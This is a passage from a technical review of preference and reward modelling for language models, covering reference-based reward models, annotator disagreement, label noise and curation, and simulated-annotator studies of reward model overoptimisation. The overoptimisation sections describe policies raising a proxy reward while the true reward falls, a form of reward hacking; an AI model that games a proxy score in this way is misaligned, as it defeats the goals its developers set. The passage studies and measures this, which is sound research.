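The same holds for the most striking result in a single category. On science and technology questions, POLAR-7B scored 81.0%, against 54.8% for the best rival in the headline comparison. The conventional 7-billion-parameter model also scored 54.8%, and the version with a reference but no pre-training scored 77.4%. The reference therefore accounts for about 23 of the 26 points. It probably contains the right answer to many such questions, and checking a response against a correct answer is easier than judging it unaided. (One rival did reach 60.7% in this category when it saw the reference, which would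 have reduced the lead to 20 points.)

The reference may also reveal GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 gave it the highest score. A candidate that resembles it is therefore likely to have other qualities that GPT-4 scores highly. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of the pairs that Zhou and colleagues checked. A lead of a few points at this level of accuracy could partly reflect agreement with GPT-4 in particular.

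The claimed reduction in labels also needs correcting. The paper contrasts POLAR's 150,000 labelled examples with tens of millions for other methods, but it describes the Skywork models in the comparison as trained on only 80,000 preference pairs. The larger Skywork model came within 4 points of POLAR-7B without any reference.

The comparison is reasonable for a developer who already has a good response to every training prompt and wants to use it as effectively as possible. In the policy experiments, GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models wrote these reference responses. Training the policy to imitate them directly left its average at 56.4, no better than at the start, while reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B raised it to 63.2. A developer without references would have to obtain them first, though Dou and colleagues mention preliminary signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar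 reasoning can work. The 5.8 points are very weak evidence that unlabelled comparisons can replace forum votes or human labels.

### Later work without human labels

No other group seems to have published a repeat of POLAR's scaling runs. InternLM, the project behind the models, has released the pre-trained checkpoint as *POLAR 7B Base*, so outsiders could at least repeat the fine-tuning and compare the result with conventional models also trained to use references.

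*GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a generative reward model that reasons before it judges, and enlarges its training set with machine-labelled examples. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) freeze a vision-language model and train only a linear layer to score an image's caption from the web above an altered version of that caption. They use human labels only to choose which of the frozen model's internal layers to read from. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark of preference judgments about images. Their pairs differ from POLAR's because the alteration usually makes the caption worse, so the training task is already close to judging quality.

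Li and colleagues also found that two such layers, trained on separate halves of the same data, tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image). The choice of pairs affects what the model learns even when nobody labels the comparisons, and a single benchmark may not show the difference.

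## Disagreement, noise and curation in preference labels

Disagreement in human labels limits the preference models trained on them. Some of it comes from carelessness or chance, which a developer can reduce by paying for better labels. The rest reflects lasting differences in what people want.

### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues found that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of summary comparisons. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, so careless labellers were probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and researchers made the same choice about 63% of the time.

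Later datasets fall in the same range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. In *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, people repeated comparisons for 100 prompts in each of five languages. The two sets of labels matched 67.4% of the time on average, from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, four annotators who had passed a screening test judged each pair, and agreement averaged 67.0%.

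### From agreement to a loss floor

Agreement between two people is usually lower than the accuracy of one label, because either person can make a mistake. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p, an agreement rate of a implies

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the research reports, a is 0.714, which gives p = 0.83 if all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, where every pair is either obvious or a coin-flip, an agreement rate of 71.4% would mean that 57% of the pairs are coin-flips and that a perfect model would match only 71.4% of single labels. The noise-floor entropy formula converts both cases into a loss.

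| | Research reports | Multilingual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 71.4% | 67.4% |
| Best possible accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | 83% | 79% |
| Best possible accuracy if pairs are obvious or coin-flips | 71% | 67% |
| Loss floor if all pairs are equally hard | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Loss floor if pairs are obvious or coin-flips | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If annotators judge independently, the true floor lies between the two values. An agreement rate therefore determines the floor to within about 0.06 but leaves the best possible accuracy uncertain by 12 points.

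The paper on research reports treats 71.4% accuracy as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. Because its own model reaches 65.7%, the paper concludes that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs. That conclusion holds only if nearly all the pairs either have an obvious answer or are labeled essentially at random. If all the pairs are equally hard, a perfect model would be right 83% of the time, and the paper's model could still improve substantially.

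Anthropic's figures suggest that a model can predict annotators' choices better than other people can. Its preference models agreed with about 72% of crowdworkers' helpfulness choices, while researchers agreed with about 63% of crowdworkers' choices. The two figures probably cover different comparisons, but a gap in this direction would make sense if crowdworkers shared tastes that the researchers did not.

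### Which errors more labels remove

If the experts' disagreements are random mistakes and each expert is right on 83% of pairs, a majority vote of three is right 92% of the time, and a majority vote of five 96%. If instead 83% of people really prefer response 1 and 17% prefer response 2, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of that split, but a new user still has a 17% chance of preferring response 2. A preference model trained only on majority votes would be overconfident about what that user wants.

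Asking the same person twice helps to separate random inconsistency from differences in taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information, asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response as before 68.0% of the time. If their inconsistency was random, a single label matched the person's actual preference about 80% of the time, and two people with identical tastes would also agree on only 68% of pairs. Random inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement in the datasets above. However, the sample is small and the task is different. A convincing test would measure how often people agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs.

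Collecting more labels also does not remove a bias that annotators share. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may, by chance, have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. If annotators favour what they read last, additional annotators would tend to repeat the error, and the agreement rate would not reveal it.

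### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random label errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the training pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) did this with several datasets and model sizes, and found that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

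A short calculation shows why accuracy and score gaps behave so differently. If annotators prefer response 1 with probability p and someone flips a share ε of the labels, the recorded preference becomes

p′ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If annotators prefer response 1 with probability p = 0.73 and a fraction ε = 0.3 of labels are flipped, the probability that a label favors response 1 falls to p′ = 0.59. Response 1 is still preferred, so a model with unlimited data would rank the pair correctly, but the gap between the scores would shrink from 1 to 0.37. The size of the gap matters for reinforcement learning. Retuning the KL penalty would only partly correct the shrinkage, because flipping shrinks wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones.

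With limited data, flipping also makes each label less informative. For closely matched responses, a flip rate of ε multiplies the information a label carries about the gap by (1 − 2ε)². A label therefore carries 64% as much information as a clean one at a flip rate of 10%, and 16% as much at 30%. A developer with 30% random flips would need about six times as many comparisons for the same precision. The loss of accuracy is small, though, because accuracy rises slowly with data. If each doubling of the data adds one percentage point, as in the natural-logarithm reading of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness formula, flipping 10% of the labels should lower accuracy by about 0.6 points, which is close to the measured 0.9.

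Errors in recorded preference strength seem to do even less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from graded preferences ("slightly better", "much better") with a loss designed for them. Shifting the grades systematically left its RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Replacing grades with random ones lowered accuracy gradually, to 53.2% when all were random.

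Real mistakes are unlikely to be this evenly spread. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the pair, and estimates that chance with a neural network. If annotators make mistakes mainly when a wrong answer is long and confident, a model can learn to prefer long, confident answers, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce that preference. The robustness of preference models to random flips is weak evidence that they are robust to this kind of error.

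Two studies corrected labels that looked wrong, instead of adding errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference and found that the weakest 20% of pairs hurt the preference model, while flipping their labels improved its validation accuracy. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model's judgments to decide which labels to flip, and flipped 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in OpenAI's summarisation data. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

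These results suggest that a large minority of the labels were wrong, but the correction also brings the labels closer to the correcting model's judgments. If the test labels or the judge favor the same kinds of responses as that model, the improvement will look larger than it is. The WorldPM study left its forum votes unfiltered for a similar reason.

### Using the strength of a preference

HelpSteer2-Preference is an older example of a small, carefully labelled dataset. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, rating one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely and another 22% with an average near zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

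This filtering raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa) from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of that increase comes simply from removing the judgments that disagreed. RewardBench accuracy is better evidence for the filtering. It fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the disputed 10% was put back into the training data, and further to 92.3% when all the annotations were used instead of the closest three. But each accuracy figure comes from whichever of several saved checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench itself, so differences of about one point are not strong evidence.

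They also compared three ways of training on the labels. Let Δ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and let m be the recorded strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The regular Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), which ignores m. The other two are

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, trains the model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss weights each pair by its preference strength m, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

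| Score gap Δ | Strength m | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model ranks the responses correctly, but its margin loss is three times the regular loss for guessing. The scaled loss is smaller than the margin loss for correct rankings and larger for the serious mistake in the last row. The model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while the other two each scored 91.5%. When all three started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% for the scaled loss, 93.0% for the margin loss and 92.7% for the regular loss.

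Wang, Bukharin and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be more robust to labelling errors, because they believe errors are more common among slight preferences. The Bradley–Terry model also implies this pattern, since about 45% of labels should favour the worse response when the true score gap is 0.2, compared with about 5% when the gap is 3.

Slight preferences seem to be less reliable than strong ones. Meta's preference model matched 81% of its annotators' strongest preferences and 55% of their weakest. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, although there were so few comparisons that this difference could be chance. Some slight preferences are not errors. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should use "slightly better" only for minor differences or matters of personal taste, and should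 prefer the shorter response if nothing else separates the two.

The scaled loss also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 73 people slightly prefer response 1 and 27 people strongly prefer response 2. A strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, so the total weights are 73 and 81, and the scaled loss gives response 2 the higher score although most people chose response 1. This may be what a developer wants, but the scores no longer predict how many people will prefer each response. Researchers also can't compare the loss curves or floors of models trained with different versions of the loss.

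### Curating tens of millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger attempt to improve label quality. The Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. The first stage of curation covered about a million pairs and repeated this cycle eight times:

1. Human annotators check a set of pairs, using search engines and language models to verify facts and code. Their labels form the gold set.
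2. The team trains a Bradley–Terry preference model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the gold set.
3. A program finds new pairs resembling those that the preference model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label the new pairs after seeing similar examples from the gold set, and the program combines their votes.

The second stage needed no further human work. If the best preference model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a preference model on the gold set alone as a further check. Curation left 26 million pairs.

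Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be closer to 100,000, or less than half a percent of the final data. Each verified pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The team trained seven preference models on the curated pairs.

| Starting model | Parameters | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
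| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters, so better data more than made up for a fortyfold difference in size. Within the Qwen3 series, the gain per doubling of size fell from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5, so a straight line in the logarithm of size would overestimate the scores of larger models. The starting model also mattered. The two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same pairs differed by 6.5 points, more than Qwen3 gained between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

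### Curated against uncurated data

The team tested the effect of curation on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not improve on the initial preference model, while curated pairs raised the average score steadily. Training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

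The team also flipped the labels of discarded pairs and added these pairs to the 26 million, which raised the Llama 3.1 model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. It did not verify the flipped labels, but many of the original ones were apparently wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

In the first cycle of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, and human curation added 2.3. In a separate test, the gain from human curation came mostly from giving people good guidelines and tools. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Giving them a description of what a good response should contain raised the gain to 1.1, and giving them search engines and language models as well raised it to 3.2.

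Agreement with the gold labels follows a similar pattern.

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who used language models and followed detailed guidelines, so this comparison favours methods that do the same. The weak result for language models alone reflects the judges available in 2024 and 2025. The team could not afford to run automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, and newer models may need less human guidance.

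Filtering for agreement could also raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting people's preferences. The team acknowledges that its guidelines may miss minority preferences, and suspects that curated data helps partly because benchmark pairs have clear winners. The Llama 3.1 model matched 77.3% of uncurated votes from Chatbot Arena users, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, so curation did help to predict ordinary people's choices. A Qwen3 model the same size as the Llama 3.1 model matched only 70.6%, so part of that gain depended on the starting model.

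### Label quality in scaling laws

No published study seems to have fitted a scaling law for preference models that includes a term for label quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes closest. In one set of runs, a simulated annotator gave labels that contradicted the true scores 33.6% of the time. The quality of the selected responses still rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the points fit the curve less closely. Noise changes a constant in the paper's theorem but is not a variable in the fitted formula.

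The natural adjustment for random flips, which replaces the number of comparisons D with (1 − 2ε)²D, cannot explain the Skywork result. Even if 30% of the 12 million uncurated labels had been flipped at random (ε = 0.3), the pairs would have been equivalent to about 1.9 million clean ones, many times the roughly 80,000 pairs in the seed data. Adding them should have improved the preference model, but it did not. The uncurated pairs may have been repetitive, or their labels may have been wrong in consistent ways. A single measure of label accuracy would not distinguish consistent errors from random ones, even though random errors only delay a preference model's convergence to the right ranking and consistent errors make it converge to a different one.

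## Experiments with a simulated annotator

Consistent labelling errors are hard to study with human comparisons because nobody knows a response's true score. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a large preference model as the annotator. They treat its score as the truth and call it the gold reward. An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts.
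2. The gold model scores both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.
3. The researchers train smaller preference models, called proxies, on these labels.
4. They improve a policy using a proxy's scores (the proxy reward) and measure the gold reward of its new responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and held out 10,000 of these for testing.

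One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The proxy reward of the top response rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. This is overoptimisation, where further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward. The gold reward behaves erratically on single prompts, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly to a peak and then declines.

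### Measuring the optimisation in best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the improved policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives this divergence. Rank all the responses that the policy might write by proxy reward, and let u be the share of them that a given response beats. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n sampling makes a response n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses. The average of log u is −1/n, so

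KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 5.9 when n = 1,000 and 10.0 when n = 60,000, so best-of-n sampling needs a very large number of responses to move a policy far.

The calculation assumes that no response is sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general an upper bound. If a policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the proxy scores yes higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in 100 million, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.02. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers but not for one-word answers.

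### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R(d) be the gain in gold reward over the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in policy training.) The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

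Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

To find the best-of-n peak, set the derivative of αd − βd² to zero. This gives α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and substituting this into the formula gives its height:

R = α²/(4β)

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

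If α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gain peaks at 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, where d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4.

| Responses to choose from, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 10 responses achieves most of the maximum gain, but choosing from 60,000 loses a third of that maximum. A better proxy with half the β would double the peak to 1.2 and move it to a KL divergence of 16.

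For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β·e^(α/β − 1). Because of the exponential, the peak is more sensitive to the proxy's quality than it is for best-of-n sampling. If α/β is 3, lowering β by 10% raises the peak by about 26% for reinforcement learning and 11% for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the proxy. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward would partly select for noise. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but would never fall. They associate this effect with α. The gold reward falls only if the proxy has another kind of error, such as a preference for long answers learned from data in which longer answers were better. Strong selection then finds answers longer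 than any in the training data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. They expect errors of this kind to account for most of β.

### Proxy size and data in the first simulations

With 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, but β was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the height of the peak from the proxy's size.

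They found no comparably clean trend for the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed irregularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of guessing. Larger proxies did not need much less data to improve on guessing, although this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results.

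A shortage of parameter updates does not fully explain the threshold. Training for four passes instead of one on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and left gold reward unchanged. One pass through 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially higher gold reward.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They describe their evidence for this as weak. If it is true, a developer could use a proxy's held-out loss to predict how far it is safe to optimise against it.

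The KL divergence at which the simulated annotator's score peaks depends on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so a limit found for best-of-n sampling does not apply to reinforcement learning. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because its responses were better to begin with, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

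A developer can also spend labels in stages, retraining the proxy on responses from the latest policy. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula therefore predicts that splitting the work into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the formula does not hold at short distances.

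### How much the simulation's design matters

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the 46,000 labels to imitate human disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five copies of each proxy with different random seeds and scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among the copies. Both rules are practical versions of the pessimistic policy that Zhu and colleagues studied in theory. With either rule, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. For the 44-million-parameter proxy, the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than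 with a single proxy when labels were exact, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Larger proxies and more data gave further gains.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) is a simulation framework that uses prompted language models as annotators. Most of the overoptimisation in it came from random label flips, and 25% was the lowest flip rate tested that produced it. Gao and colleagues had seen overoptimisation with exact labels. Whether a simulation shows a peak within the tested range therefore depends on its noise level, its models and its optimisation method, so a peak at n = 147 in one setting is weak evidence for the right n in another.

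The decline after the peak comes partly from best-of-n sampling itself. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the method overoptimises when n is large, and proposes a pessimistic alternative whose performance does not fall as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is still statistically optimal under mild conditions, if the goal is to beat the original policy's responses as often as possible. It also gives a variant that removes the overoptimisation.

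### Overoptimisation without a separate preference model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it trains the policy directly on comparisons and never searches for responses that score well under a separate proxy. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point.

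GPT-4 then judged how often the policy's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse from there. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

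The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm a peak but do not show which formula describes it.

The experiment also lacks a gold model in the strict sense, because people provided the training labels and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labellers'. With 256 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so small differences between runs are unreliable.

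Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with each preferred once. If the starting policy makes these two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. A policy that gives each a probability of 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 0.5% and the third response 99%, even though nobody compared the third with anything. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a policy can reach a low loss while favouring responses nobody has judged. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit preference model had a clear relationship with the win rate.

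### A law for the number of comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, addresses the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, each possible response has its own gold reward, independent of the others and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The policy can use M comparisons and can move away from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that

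gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain grows no faster than √K while the KL budget limits it, and no faster than √log M once the comparisons limit it.

The proof derives a limit from each resource separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: if a new distribution has KL divergence K from an old one, the average of any quantity f under the new distribution is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. The starting policy chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so under that policy the reward is normally distributed around the overall average. Setting f to t times the reward's distance from that average gives, for any positive t,

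gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit for data comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M of them. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible on average. Even if all their rewards were known, the best a policy could do is pick the highest, and the expected maximum of m normal variables is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean. The limit becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) after allowing for prompts where no compared response is above average.

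Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. If the dataset compares every pair within a group of √(2M) responses, exact labels determine the group's complete ranking. Choosing the best admissible member then gains about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}) for large M and K. Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels give the same result for large M if the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

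The law suggests increasing the KL budget in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, n should grow as a power of M, with an exponent between a half and one.

### The test on real language models

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They evaluated proxies trained on ten dataset sizes, from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

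For testing, the policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers varied n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

They fitted a + b·f(M) to the ten gains, with four choices of f. The table shows R² for three of these under exponential tilting. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in prediction error between √log M and log M, corrected for multiple tests.

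| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 1.000 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.002 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M, and growth in proportion to M fitted even worse. With exact labels, √log M fitted better than log M for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the data do not show which of the two fits better, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better.

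This difficulty was predictable because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Even if the ten gains had followed √log M exactly, a linear fit in log M would have reached an R² of 0.998.

### What the law implies for developers

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again, to 4.57, would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, a further 4,000-fold increase. Under a log M law, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would be enough to repeat the gain. The two formulas fit the smallest proxy equally well but differ by a factor of eight in how much data the next step would take. Even the lower figure is about 100 times the 1.4 million human comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2.

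For smaller increases, the law still predicts noticeable gains. Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would add about 9% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000, compared with about 13% for the first doubling, from 600 to 1,200.

### How well the evidence supports the law

The fits did not include a saturating power law, c − A·M^(−α), the form ordinary scaling laws would suggest. With an exponent of 0.054, this curve differs from a √log M curve by at most 0.3% of the total gain across the tested range. Even at 1.2 billion comparisons, it predicts 91% as much additional gain as √log M does. It has one more adjustable constant, so it should fit at least as well, but unlike √log M, it has a ceiling.

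The largest proxy's gains may have been approaching a ceiling. If the ten gains had followed √log M exactly, a fit to √M would have had an R² of about 0.82. The R² was 0.80 for the smallest proxy with exact labels but only 0.72 for the largest, so the largest proxy's gains probably flattened faster than √log M. The upper limit on n could contribute to this, because it limits how good the best response can be to the best of 8,192.

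Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. The measured gain may owe more to the variety of prompts than to the number of comparisons. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt would have 300,000 prompts at the same M and might see a different curve. Each parameter update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset provided only one update. Some of the early improvement may therefore have come from the proxy moving away from its random starting scores.

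The theory does not apply directly to the experiment either. Under the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but every test response in the experiment was new, so all of the gain came from generalisation. Aouad and colleagues intend p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts, but the theory still limits the policy to responses that someone has compared.

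A preference model that learns from shared features can exceed the theoretical limit. Suppose the gold reward is a weighted sum of 10 normally distributed features. A thousand comparisons would determine the weights closely enough to rank responses that nobody has compared. The best of a million new responses would then score nearly 4.9 standard deviations above average, while the theorem's limit for M = 1,000 is at most 3.9. The √log M formula is therefore better seen as an empirical fit with suggestive theoretical support than as a limit on what preference models can achieve.

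Aouad and colleagues examined the rewards for four test prompts, and none were normally distributed. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which would make exceptionally good responses rarer than the theory assumes. The formula still fitted well, which is a mildly encouraging sign that it generalizes.
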